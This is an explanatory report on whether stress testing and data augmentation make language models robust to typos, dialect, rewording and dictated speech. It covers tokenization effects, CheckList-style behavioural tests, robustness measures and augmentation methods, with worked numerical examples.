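# Can data augmentation and stress testing make language models robust to real-world language variation?

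## Language variation, brittleness and how robustness is measured

Robustness to language variation is the ability of a natural language processing (NLP) model to keep giving the right output when people say the same thing in different ways. NLP models learn from text how to classify, translate or write it, and they range from the small classifiers of 2018 to the large language models behind today's chatbots. Many score well on clean test sentences but worse on what people actually type or dictate, a weakness researchers call brittleness. Developers' two main remedies are stress tests, which are test sets built to probe a known or suspected weakness, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing examples to the training data.

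### One request in six forms

Language variation includes differences in spelling, wording, grammar, dialect and register (the level of formality), as well as features of speech that remain in a transcript. An ordinary request to a phone assistant can contain all of them.

| Form | The request | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Please remind me to call the doctor tomorrow morning. | |
| With typos | Plese remind me to call the doctro tomorow morning. | Letters |
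| Reworded | I have to phone the doctor tomorrow morning, so set me a reminder. | Word choice and order |
| In dialect (Scots) | Gonnae mind me tae phone the doctor the morn's mornin. | Vocabulary, grammar and spelling |
| Social-media style | remind me 2 call the dr tmrw morning plsss | Abbreviation, lengthening, lost punctuation |
| Dictated | um so can you remind me to like call the doctor uh tomorrow tomorrow morning | Fillers, repetition, no sentence breaks |

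People misspell words both by accident ("doctro") and on purpose ("plsss"). Sperduti and Moreo (2025) draw this distinction in their survey, *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, and note that sociolinguists avoid the word "misspelling" altogether because a spelling may mark a region or a group, or help its writer avoid censorship. Running a spelling corrector before the model is therefore only a partial solution. "Labor" and "labour" are both correct, and a tool that standardises dialect removes information that some tasks need.

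When people dictate to a language model, software may change their words before the model receives them. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, therefore distinguish what a person said from what the dictation tool sent, which may be a tidied or shortened rewrite. In their test material, a conversational version of a question had about 69 words, with about eight fillers, compared with 41 words for the written version. However, a language model wrote the conversational versions without any recorded audio, so they contain hesitations and run-on sentences but not the mishearings of a real speech recogniser.

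### Why one typo can change so much

Most language models process text as subword tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as individual letters. A tokenizer splits the text into these tokens and turns each one into a number, and the model looks up a learned vector, a list of values, for each number. The usual way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which starts with single symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text into a new symbol until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. As a result, frequent words become single tokens, while rare words remain split into several.

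Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, give the example of "doctor", which the tokenizers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 (language models from OpenAI and Meta) both keep as one token. If the last two letters are swapped, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the word into doct + ro, and Llama's splits it into do + ct + ro. The model then no longer receives the vector for "doctor", which it learned from many sentences about medicine. It receives vectors for two or three fragments that it has seen mostly inside other words. A very common typo may not be split, because a tokenizer built from web pages in which "teh" is frequent is likely to have a token for it.

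To find out how much the tokenizer matters, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about one billion parameters (adjustable values) each. The models had the same architecture, the same mix of training data and matched starting values, and differed only in their tokenizers. On some 5,000 altered versions of easy questions, they lost on average between 17 and 27 percent of their clean accuracy, depending on the tokenizer. This spread is hard to attribute to anything else, although the most robust model also had the lowest clean accuracy, 76 percent against an average of 84. Fragmentation doesn't explain all of the loss. The model that reads text byte by byte, and so has no familiar words to break, still lost 14 percent on noisy English, close to the average of 15. Six of the fourteen models also failed a question about the number of days in a week when "week" was replaced with "weak",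 though both words are whole tokens.

A developer also cannot simply swap the tokenizer later. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) reports that BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, did even worse on misspelled text when it was given other tokenizers after its original training.

Models can partly recover words that have been split into unfamiliar tokens. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that Llama 2 normally receives as one token and split them into several without changing any letters. At each layer, they checked whether the model's internal state at the last piece was closest to the vector of the original word. In the best layer, it was for more than 80 percent of the words, compared with about 40 percent when a typo caused the split. Unfamiliar pieces are therefore a smaller obstacle than wrong or missing letters. Hu and colleagues found a compatible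 pattern when they measured accuracy across 18 kinds of edit. The change in accuracy correlated strongly with the share of a question's original tokens that survived (r = 0.79), but only weakly with the share of new tokens (r = −0.28).

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) traces how models make this repair, rebuilding words from single characters, and presents evidence that their later reasoning depends on the rebuilt forms. The repair also depends on training. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), models that had only been pretrained could not coherently continue a text given to them character by character, whereas versions trained further on instructions and answers did much better. Larger models also cope better, according to Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024) in *Tokenization Falling Short*, though those they tested remained sensitive to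 typos.

### Why a reworded sentence is a different problem

"Set me a reminder" consists entirely of common tokens, so the model has nothing to reassemble. It has to recognise that different words in a different order make the same request, and it goes wrong if it has tied the output to a particular phrasing, such as "remind me". The dialect version poses both problems. "Tae" is an unusual spelling of "to", but "mind" is an ordinary English word with an intact token, and the model has to know Scots to understand it as "remind".

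The two problems also respond differently to training. Srivastava and Chiang (2024), in *We're Calling an Intervention*, adapted language models to text they altered in controlled ways. A few additional examples improved the models' handling of character-level variation, but the gains soon levelled off. The models needed far more data to handle new words or new meanings, but then improved greatly. Training that helps with a typo like "doctro" may therefore do little for a phrase like "the morn's mornin".

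Whether word-level edits or paraphrases lower accuracy more depends on how the paraphrases were written. In *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), word-level edits such as typos lowered accuracy more than paraphrases did for every model in the main comparison, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. But GPT-4o wrote those paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues concede that it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

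### Artificial and natural variation

A perturbation is a deliberate edit to an input, such as a swapped letter or a reworded sentence. It is meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same. Romanou and colleagues also require that the edit not remove information needed to answer. They had a language model judge samples of every kind of edit, and three expert annotators labelled some of the riskier ones. All the crucial information survived in 99.8 percent of the judged cases.

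Robustness tests should check that an edit preserves the question, because otherwise a model can look brittle when it has correctly answered what it was asked. Hu and colleagues found that rewriting spoken questions in terse textbook form lowered accuracy by 24.1 percent in relative terms. The loss shrank to 14.9 percent when they kept only the items that a judging model considered the same question. Whether an edit changes the meaning also depends on the task. The extra letters in "plsss" change nothing about a reminder, but "goooood" in a film review carries emphasis that a sentiment system should detect.

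Artificial variation is generated by rules or a model, while natural variation occurs when people use language without being asked to vary it. Belinkov and Bisk (2017) introduced this distinction to the literature in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, which found that both kinds broke the translation systems of the time. Their artificial edits included swapping two neighbouring letters ("noise" to "nosie") and hitting an adjacent key ("noide"). For natural errors, they collected mistakes from Wikipedia's edit histories and language learners' essays, then inserted them into clean sentences wherever the correct form of the word occurred.

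By a strict standard, that second procedure is a mixture, since a person made the error but a program decided where to put it. Sperduti and Moreo call such errors hybrid and reserve "natural" for misspellings found in place. Other material is also partly natural and partly artificial. Native speakers wrote the variants for Altıntaş and colleagues on request. Ravichander and colleagues, as Sperduti and Moreo report, had people retype questions with no chance to correct themselves, which yields genuine slips in text the typists had not composed. A single artificial typo may look exactly like a human one, but a collection of artificial typos differs from a collection of human ones in which errors occur, how often, in which words and together with what else.

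### Two kinds of model

Models are usually evaluated by held-out accuracy, which is their accuracy on unseen examples from the same source as their training data. This predicts performance in use reasonably well as long as users write like the text in that source. If they don't, there is a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use, which held-out accuracy does not detect.

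The evidence on robustness concerns two different kinds of system. The first is the fine-tuned classifier, a general language model such as BERT that is trained further on labelled examples of one task and then chooses among a few fixed labels. Its developer owns the task's training data and can add altered copies to it directly. Such models could be very fragile. In *Adv-BERT* (2020), the accuracy of a BERT classifier that sorted sentences by sentiment fell from 92.9 percent to 86.1 percent with one random typo in the sentence and to 39.3 percent with ten.

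A prompted large model answers a plain-text instruction, often with no training for that specific task. Typos and dialect can then affect the instruction as well as the material it applies to. Few outsiders know what such a model was trained on, so it is hard to say whether test data come from the same source as the training data. Researchers instead use the score on an unaltered benchmark as the clean reference. They must also allow for answers that change even when the input doesn't. When Hu and colleagues gave their models the same clean questions twice, under settings meant to remove randomness, 7.5 percent of the answers still changed between right and wrong.

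### The measures

Suppose a model answers ten requests in a clean version and in three altered ones.

| Version | Requests answered correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 to 9 | 90% |
| Typos | 1 to 6 | 60% |
| Reworded | 1 to 7, and 10 | 80% |
| Dictated | 3 to 9 | 70% |

The average drop is the commonest measure:

average drop = clean accuracy − mean accuracy over the altered versions

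Here the drop is 90 − 70 = 20 percentage points. To compare strong and weak models, Altıntaş and colleagues divide the drop by the clean accuracy, which gives 20 / 90, or about 22 percent. Researchers do not always make clear which of the two figures they are reporting.

Worst-case accuracy comes in two versions. One takes the lowest score among the altered versions:

worst-case accuracy by version = min(60%, 80%, 70%) = 60%

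Romanou and colleagues work in this way when they report the largest drop within a group of perturbations. The stricter version counts a request only if the model gets every form of it right:

worst-case accuracy by item = requests correct in all versions / all requests

Only requests 3 to 6 pass, so the figure is 40 percent. Adding variants can lower both numbers but never raise them, so comparisons between studies that use different sets of variants mean little. Searching for the most damaging edit lowers the numbers further. In *Adv-BERT*, accuracy was 86.1 percent with a single random typo, but 69.0 percent when the typo was placed using the model's gradients, which show which parts of the input most influence the output.

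Consistency ignores correctness and asks whether the answer stayed the same:

consistency = items with the same answer in both versions / all items

Rewording lowered the example model's accuracy by only ten points, because its answers to requests 8 and 9 became wrong but its answer to request 10 became right. Three of the ten answers changed, so consistency is 70 percent. A drop in accuracy can understate how many answers changed because gains and losses cancel. Consistency doesn't measure correctness, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer scores perfectly. The effect of a perturbation on consistency should also be judged against how often answers change when the model is given identical text twice.

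Romanou and colleagues combine these ideas in a brittleness score. They mark each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then split the total variance into two parts. One part comes from some items being harder than others, and the other comes from the model answering the same item correctly in one version and incorrectly in another. The score is the second part divided by the total. In the example, the total variance is 0.1875 and the within-item part is 0.125, so two thirds of the variance comes from how the request was phrased.

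To compare remedies, one more figure is useful, the share of the gap closed:

share of the gap closed = (altered-text score after the remedy − altered-text score before) / (clean score before − altered-text score before)

If training on altered text raised the model's average on the three altered versions from 70 to 80 percent, it would have closed (80 − 70) / (90 − 70), or half, of the gap. This report calculates that fraction to compare experiments with different tasks and scales; the studies themselves mostly report raw scores. The fraction is unstable when the original gap is small, and it must be read alongside any change in clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 extra training on speech-like questions, and in one setting its accuracy on conversational speech rose from 57.2 to 58.3 percent while its clean accuracy fell from 60.9 to 58.0. By the formula, the training closed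 1.1 / 3.7, or about 30 percent, of the gap. The two final scores are close mostly because clean accuracy fell by 2.9 points.

### Four views and five questions

Researchers who favour testing by capability want developers to list what a model must do and check each item with behavioural tests, which are stress tests that examine one stated behaviour using only inputs and outputs. Those who favour data augmentation would train models on altered text until the alterations stop causing errors. Others expect most robustness to come from broad pretraining, because a large enough sample of internet text already contains typos, slang and many dialects. A fourth group wants to collect language from real speakers and users because they think neither rules nor models reproduce how people write and talk.

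Five questions divide them:

- Does a model that has trained on artificial variation also do better on natural variation?
- Does training on the tests a model failed teach it the capability, or only the form of the test?
- Do adversarial examples, inputs found by searching for an edit that makes a given model fail, expose failures that ordinary users would meet?
- How sensitive are current large models to variation, and can further training remove what sensitivity remains?
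- Do scores on stress tests predict how well a system works with real people?

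## The case for testing models capability by capability

A sentiment classifier can label 93 percent of held-out reviews correctly and still misread nearly every sentence of one kind, if such sentences are rare in the test data. Advocates of capability testing therefore consider a single accuracy figure poor evidence that a model is fit for use. They point to software engineering, where developers test the parts of a program separately. A careful developer of a payroll program would check overtime, tax and sick pay one by one, including rare cases, and would not release the program just because it got most of a random sample of payslips right.

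Held-out accuracy can also hide a model's reliance on a shortcut, a superficial cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. The cue works just as well on held-out examples because they come from the same source.

### The stress tests of 2018

The approach developed in work on natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) sorted a sample of a leading system's mistakes by apparent cause. In 29 percent, the system seemed to have judged by how many words the sentences shared. In another 13 percent, a word such as "no" or "not" had pushed it towards "contradiction". The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) credits this work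 with introducing the term "stress test" to the field.

Naik and colleagues then wrote programs that generated thousands of sentence pairs aimed at these weaknesses. The competence tests require knowledge of antonyms ("I love the Cinderella story" paired with "I hate the Cinderella story") or of quantities. The distraction tests add a statement that is always true, such as "and true is true", which leaves the answer unchanged. The noise test introduces a swapped or mistyped letter into the hypothesis. Only the distraction and noise edits preserve meaning, and only the noise edits resemble ordinary language variation.

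The accuracies of two of the six systems, in percent, show what the held-out score concealed. Guessing at random would give 33.

| Test | Nie and Bansal's system | Chen and others' system |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | 74.2 | 73.7 |
| Antonyms | 15.1 | 11.6 |
| Quantities | 21.2 | 30.3 |
| Distraction: word overlap | 47.2 | 58.3 |
| Distraction: negation | 39.5 | 52.4 |
| Distraction: length | 48.2 | 63.7 |
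| Spelling errors | 51.1 | 68.3 |

The systems were half a point apart on held-out data and 17 points apart on misspelled sentences. Naik and colleagues attribute the second system's resilience to a component that builds words from their letters. Both systems scored below chance on antonyms because the paired sentences shared almost every word, and the systems predicted entailment when words overlapped. Faulty test items cannot explain scores that low, because when three people checked 100 of the antonym pairs, at least two agreed that 86 of them were contradictions.

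### How CheckList works

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues turned the idea into a general method, CheckList, with supporting software (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2020). The user draws up a matrix whose rows are capabilities and whose columns are types of test. The suggested capabilities are vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms and antonyms), robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, named entities, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (what a pronoun refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. For each cell, the user works out what the capability means for the task and writes one or more tests. The tests need only inputs and outputs, so they also work on commercial models that outsiders cannot inspect.

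The three columns have different pass conditions:

- A minimum functionality test consists of simple examples with known answers. A case passes if the model gives that answer.
- An invariance test applies a meaning-preserving perturbation. A case passes if the prediction stays the same. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues count a failure only if the prediction changes and its probability also moves by more than 0.1.
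- A directional expectation test applies an edit that should push the output a known way, such as adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline. The case fails if the sentiment score rises by more than 0.1.

Invariance and directional tests compare a model's outputs with each other, so most of them need no labelled data and can start from text written by real users. Most tests of typos and rewording are one of these two types.

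To produce many cases at once, the user writes a template with slots, such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}.", and lists words for each slot. The software then generates every combination. A language model can suggest more words, which the user sorts by hand. For "I really ___ the flight", the suggestions included "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret".

### A small suite

Suppose a hotel chain is testing a classifier that estimates the probability that each message is positive. Messages that score above two thirds count as positive, those below one third as negative, and the rest as neutral.

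The first test is a minimum functionality test for negation. The template "I {don't / can't say I} {like / recommend} the {room / food / staff}." yields 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, all negative. The classifier labels the six with "don't" correctly but mislabels the six with "can't say I" as positive.

The other two tests start from four guests' messages. The invariance test swaps two neighbouring letters in each message, and the directional test adds the sentence "The staff were rude."

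| Message, with the typo in brackets | Original score | Score with typo | Score with added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room was lovely (lovley) | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Terrible (Terrbile) breakfast | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| We arrived on Tuesday (Tuesady) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Great pool, cold water (wtaer) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

"Terrbile" fails the invariance test because it changes the label from negative to neutral and moves the score by 0.38. "Wtaer" also changes the label, from positive to neutral, but passes because the score moves by only 0.06. In the directional test, the last message fails because a complaint about the staff raised its score by 0.13.

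failure rate = failed cases / all cases

| Test | Failed | Cases | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation (minimum functionality) | 6 | 12 | 50% |
| Typos (invariance) | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| Added complaint (directional) | 1 | 4 | 25% |

If the author had left "can't say I" out of the template, the first failure rate would have been zero. A failure rate depends on what the author puts into the test, so it isn't an estimate of how often guests will run into the fault.

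### What CheckList found in 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues ran their own suite on the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in late 2019. They also tested two research models, BERT and its successor RoBERTa, which they had fine-tuned on film reviews and which scored 92.7 and 94.8 percent on held-out data. These are some of the failure rates, in percent:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
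|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't.") | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Negated criticism ("The food is not poor.") | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Earlier opinion against present one | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Added negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Changed place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
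| Two letters swapped | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

BERT most clearly illustrates the advocates' argument. It was right on 91.5 percent of held-out reviews that contained negation, but it failed 84.8 percent of the cases in which the negation came last.

The most alarming figures, however, concern meaning rather than variation. Swapped letters caused some of the lowest failure rates in the suite. In a second task, deciding whether two questions from the website Quora have the same meaning, rewording caused more failures than typos did. When the second question was a paraphrase of the first, for instance with "Do you think" added in front, BERT failed to match them in 69 percent of cases and RoBERTa in 25 percent. With typos, the rates were 18.2 and 12.0 percent.

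Ribeiro and colleagues also studied whether CheckList helps other people find bugs. In a session of about five hours, the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service proposed roughly 30 tests and implemented about 20 with the researchers' help. The researchers report that the team found many previously unknown bugs, although customers had long been using the product. They don't say how many bugs the team found, and the study had no comparison group.

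A second study did have a control group. Eighteen people with NLP experience, eight from industry and ten from academia, spent two hours testing BERT on the Quora task. One third received no guidance, one third the list of capabilities, and one third both the list and the template software. The averages per person were as follows.

| Guidance | Tests written | Cases per test | Capabilities covered | Bugs worth fixing |
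|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| List of capabilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 198.0 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

Participants judged which bugs were worth fixing, but a new rater who scored the same bugs got nearly the same totals. Most of the improvement came with the list alone. With the software as well, participants produced about forty times as many cases but found less than one additional bug per person. With six people in each group, the difference between the two guided groups could easily be due to chance.

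### Equal scores, unequal models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) make the theoretical argument for such tests in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with about the same held-out accuracy. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, including the model's starting values. Two seeds may produce models that agree on data like the training set but have learned different rules. A developer who compares these models only on held-out data has no basis for choosing between them, so which rule reaches users is a matter of chance.

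Underspecification differs from the better-known problem of shortcuts that improve held-out accuracy. If doctors have drawn ink marks around suspicious moles, a model trained on the photographs scores best by relying on the ink, so every training run that produces an accurate model should learn to do so. With underspecification, some of the equally accurate models lack the fault, and a developer could choose one of them without losing accuracy.

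D'Amour and colleagues looked for the effect in language by taking five copies of BERT that differed only in their pretraining seed and fine-tuning each 20 times for natural language inference. All 100 models scored between 83.4 and 84.4 percent on held-out data of the same genres as the training text, but their scores varied far more on most of the 2018 stress tests. The rank correlation between held-out and stress-test accuracy is 1 if both put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was at most 0.17 for antonyms and negation. For spelling errors it was 0.40 and 0.43 on the two versions of the test, so held-out accuracy was a partial guide to robustness against typos.

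The result also weakens some evidence from stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test score describes one trained copy of a model, not its design. Comparing a single BERT with a single RoBERTa, as the 2020 table does, therefore can't show that RoBERTa's design or training method is more robust. Researchers would have to test several seeds of each model to show that.

### Two objections

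Critics of template-based tests complain that the sentences are stilted and cover only what the test writer thought of, and both criticisms have merit. One CheckList case reads "I don't think, given my history with airplanes, that this is an amazing staff", which few passengers would write. The ten suggested capabilities include typos and synonyms but not dialect or dictated speech, so a suite built from the list may contain no Scots, for example. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the list as a starting point, and their user study suggests that even an incomplete list leads people to test more capabilities. Invariance tests on real messages avoid the stilted sentences, but they still depend on edits the test writer thought of.

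The other objection, which Ribeiro and colleagues accept, is that passing a test shows very little. None of the commercial services failed on sentences such as "I am a black woman", which should count as neutral, but they take this to show only that the services were not unfair enough to fail such simple tests. D'Amour and colleagues' data support the objection, since a model's rank on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of its rank on another. Passing after training on the failed cases may show even less, if the model has learned only the form of the test. Like software tests, capability tests are better at finding faults than at showing that there are none, and their advocates mostly claim no more than that.

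### Tests written by language models

Developers can now have a language model write the test cases, which should make them more varied than template sentences and cheaper than handmade ones. Some methods automate the wording and let people choose which behaviours to test. Li, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing*, grouped Amazon reviews by similarity and prompted a model to write minimum functionality tests from the groups. *AutoTestForge* (2025) describes a system that also has language models write the templates, and that compares several models' answers to check the labels.

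*SYNTHEVAL* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to find weaknesses nobody had listed. Llama 2 wrote 100,000 sentences, and both Llama 2 and the classifier under test judged their sentiment. People then studied the 10,000 sentences on which the two differed most, identified 12 patterns and turned them into templates with known answers. A RoBERTa classifier with 92.4 percent accuracy on a standard benchmark got only 10.17 percent right on sentences like "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." A smaller model, DistilBERT, scored 91.0 percent on the benchmark but misread every sentence saying that the writer "was blown away by" something, while RoBERTa got 98.8 percent of those right. The method misses mistakes that both models make, because people read only sentences on which the models disagree.

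The most direct evidence on quality comes from Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024), in *GPT-HateCheck*. They started from HateCheck, a template-based test suite for hate speech detectors. For each behaviour it tests, they gave GPT-3.5 a description and at most one example, and asked it to write new messages. A second model discarded messages that did not fit the intended test, leaving 4,731 of 5,874. Human raters then examined messages from part of the set. After filtering, 92.65 percent had the intended label, hateful or not. Paid crowd raters judged that 79 percent tested the intended behaviour, while one expert put the figure at 89 percent. The crowd raters agreed with each other little more often than chance, so the expert's figure is probably more reliable, but it is one person's opinion.

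The GPT-written messages exposed faults that the templates had missed. HateBERT, a detector close to the best of its time, was less accurate on them than on the templates for 13 of the 24 behaviours, by up to 30 points. It was less accurate on the templates for eight behaviours, most of which involved harmless messages that it mistook for hateful ones. The new suite therefore complements the old one but does not replace it. GPT-3.5 also wrote poor test cases when a word had to be used in an unusual sense. When asked to use a harmless word that looks like a slur, it wrote "I hope you have a transparent and fulfilling day!"

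GPT-HateCheck has a more basic gap for language variation, because Jin and colleagues left out HateCheck's spelling variations, which are not specific to hate speech. They take the new messages' low perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text) as a sign of naturalness, but fluent standard English usually has low perplexity, and the typos and dialect of real users would raise it.

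### Results on later models

The 2020 failure rates come from services and models that developers have since replaced. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a rerun. It applied CheckList's capabilities to GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 50 new chat messages and 50 new yes-or-no questions. When the prompt contained no worked examples, GPT-4o passed 84 percent of the sentiment cases with swapped letters, and Gemini passed 86 percent. Gemini changed its answer to one of the questions when "sclerosis" became "scleorsis".

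With 50 cases per test, each case counts for two percentage points, and sampling error alone could move a score by about ten points. Some edits also changed the question. GPT-4o was asked about seating every Chief Justice of the United States on an aeroplane, and its answer changed when "Chief Justice" became "female Chief Justice". No woman has held the office, so the edited question has no clear answer, but Racharak and colleagues treat the changed answer as a sign of bias.

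Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, tested models on a far larger scale. Metamorphic testing, a term from software engineering, means checking how outputs relate to each other, as invariance and directional tests do. They collected 191 such tests from the literature and ran 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, for about 560,000 cases in all. The average failure rate was 18 percent, and GPT-4's was 14 percent. Keyboard typos caused failures in 21 percent of cases and paraphrases in 17 percent.

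Those rates overstate the effect of the edits. One of the 36 tests made no edit, and the outputs still failed to match in 10 percent of cases. Cho and colleagues do not consider this instability a major concern, but if it affected the other tests equally, keyboard slips added about 11 percentage points to the failure rate and paraphrases about 7. When the researchers examined 937 failures by hand, only about 60 percent were real faults. The rest came mostly from the ambiguity of language, such as when an edit changed the right answer. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from zero to 70 percent depending on the test and the task. Developers therefore have to read a sample of the failures before acting on a failure rate.

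A failed test is harder to act on in a language model than in ordinary software, where developers can usually trace the failure to a particular piece of code. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes that developers can refine the prompt or filter the outputs, but the cause may lie in billions of parameters and in training data they have never seen.

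## The case for training on altered text

A developer who can't trace a failed test to one piece of code can still try to correct the fault through training. In data augmentation, developers edit the input of a training example in a way that leaves the right answer unchanged, then train the model on both versions. If the model treats "doctor" and "doctro" differently, its training error goes up, so training should push it to ignore the difference. Because both versions have the same answer, nobody has to annotate the altered copy.

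More training of the usual kind doesn't seem to make models robust to typos. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) compares base models with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned versions scored higher on clean text, but typos often lowered their scores at least as much as they lowered the base models' scores. On school mathematics problems in several languages, the scores of Google's instruction-tuned Gemma models fell from about 48 to 33 at a typo rate of 40 percent. One likely reason is that developers tune mostly on clean prompts.

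### Ways to alter a sentence

The table applies each of the main methods to the reminder request, "Please remind me to call the doctor tomorrow morning."

| Method | Altered sentence |
|---|---|
| Character noise | Please remind me to call the doctro tomorrow morning. |
| Synonym replacement | Please remind me to call the physician tomorrow morning. |
| Random insertion | Please remind me to physician call the doctor tomorrow morning. |
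| Random swap | Please remind doctor to call the me tomorrow morning. |
| Random deletion | Please remind me to call the doctor morning. |
| Back-translation | Remind me to phone the doctor tomorrow morning, please. |
| Paraphrase by a language model | Could you set a reminder for tomorrow morning so I don't forget to ring the doctor? |

To add character noise, a program deletes, inserts, swaps or replaces single characters in a chosen share of the words, about 10 percent in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026). Such edits imitate typing slips and rarely change the answer.

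The four word-level operations come from Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, short for "easy data augmentation". For each altered copy, a program picks one of them at random:

- Synonym replacement exchanges n words for random synonyms from a dictionary, skipping function words such as "the".
- Random insertion puts a synonym of a random word in a random position, n times.
- Random swap exchanges the positions of two random words, n times.
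- Random deletion removes each word with probability α.

The number of changes grows with the length of the sentence:

n = α × number of words

At α = 0.1, EDA makes about one change to the nine-word reminder. Wei and Zou wanted higher accuracy from small training sets rather than robustness, and they measured accuracy on ordinary test data. Across five classification tasks and two kinds of network that predate BERT, EDA raised average accuracy from 76.9 to 79.9 percent with 500 training examples, but only from 87.8 to 88.6 percent with the full training sets. Wei and Zou expected little benefit for pretrained models.

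Back-translation uses a translation system to translate a sentence into another language, such as French, and then back. The system generates new text in each direction, so the wording changes but the sentence usually stays grammatical.

A language model can paraphrase more freely, and it can follow instructions about what to keep. In *Target-Side Paraphrase Augmentation for Sign Language Translation with Large Language Models*, Dal Bianco, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to reword the translations that a system should produce, while preserving tense, register and content. GPT-4o reworded a German weather report that translates as "low-pressure areas determine our weather" to "our weather is determined by low-pressure areas". The researchers did not alter the signing that the system receives, so their experiment concerns variation in a model's output.

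*LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification* (2024) compares augmentation techniques by the accuracy of the resulting classifier. Among the techniques that use a large language model, paraphrasing was best in 56 percent of cases. Among the older techniques, inserting words that a model predicts from the context was also best in 56 percent of cases, and back-translation was best in 26 percent.

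Some of the apparent benefit of new wording may come from training on certain examples more often. In *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025), adding copies of existing examples raised a DistilBERT classifier's performance on the emotions in question by more than 76 percent. A fair comparison would therefore include a model trained on unaltered copies, but many studies leave this out.

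### Two training objectives

The simpler objective treats altered copies as ordinary examples. Let x be an input, x′ its altered copy and y the correct answer, and let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to y. For each pair, training minimises

plain loss = −log p(y | x) − log p(y | x′)

averaged over the training set. With several altered copies, each adds a term of the same form.

The other objective adds a penalty when the model's predictions for x and x′ differ. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, used it on MedGemma, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they move apart:

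KL(p, p′) = sum over all answers a of p(a) × log(p(a) / p′(a))

Here p is the distribution over answers for the original input and p′ the one for the altered copy. Because KL(p, p′) and KL(p′, p) usually differ, they averaged the two:

combined loss = ½ [KL(p, p′) + KL(p′, p)] + λ × plain loss

The weight λ sets how much correct answers count relative to matching ones. Sadanandan and Behzadan set it to 1.

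Take a chest X-ray for which the right answer is "yes". Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 under the original wording of the question and 0.4 under a paraphrase. With natural logarithms:

plain loss = −ln 0.9 − ln 0.4 = 0.105 + 0.916 ≈ 1.02

consistency term = ½ (0.551 + 0.751) = 0.651

combined loss ≈ 1.02 + 0.65 = 1.67

A training step moves the predictions against the slope of the loss. To keep the arithmetic short, this example applies the step directly to the log-odds of "yes", ln(p / (1 − p)), with a step size of 0.5. In a real model, the step changes parameters that affect both predictions.

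| | Original | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" before the step | 0.900 | 0.400 |
| Log-odds before | 2.197 | −0.405 |
| Slope of the plain loss | −0.100 | −0.600 |
| Slope of the consistency term | 0.367 | −0.562 |
| Slope of the combined loss | 0.267 | −1.162 |
| Log-odds after (before − 0.5 × slope) | 2.064 | 0.176 |
| Probability of "yes" after the step | 0.887 | 0.544 |

The model now answers the paraphrase correctly and is slightly less confident about the original. With the same step size, the plain loss would have given 0.904 for the original and 0.474 for the paraphrase, so the model would still have answered "no" to the paraphrase. Further steps would correct that.

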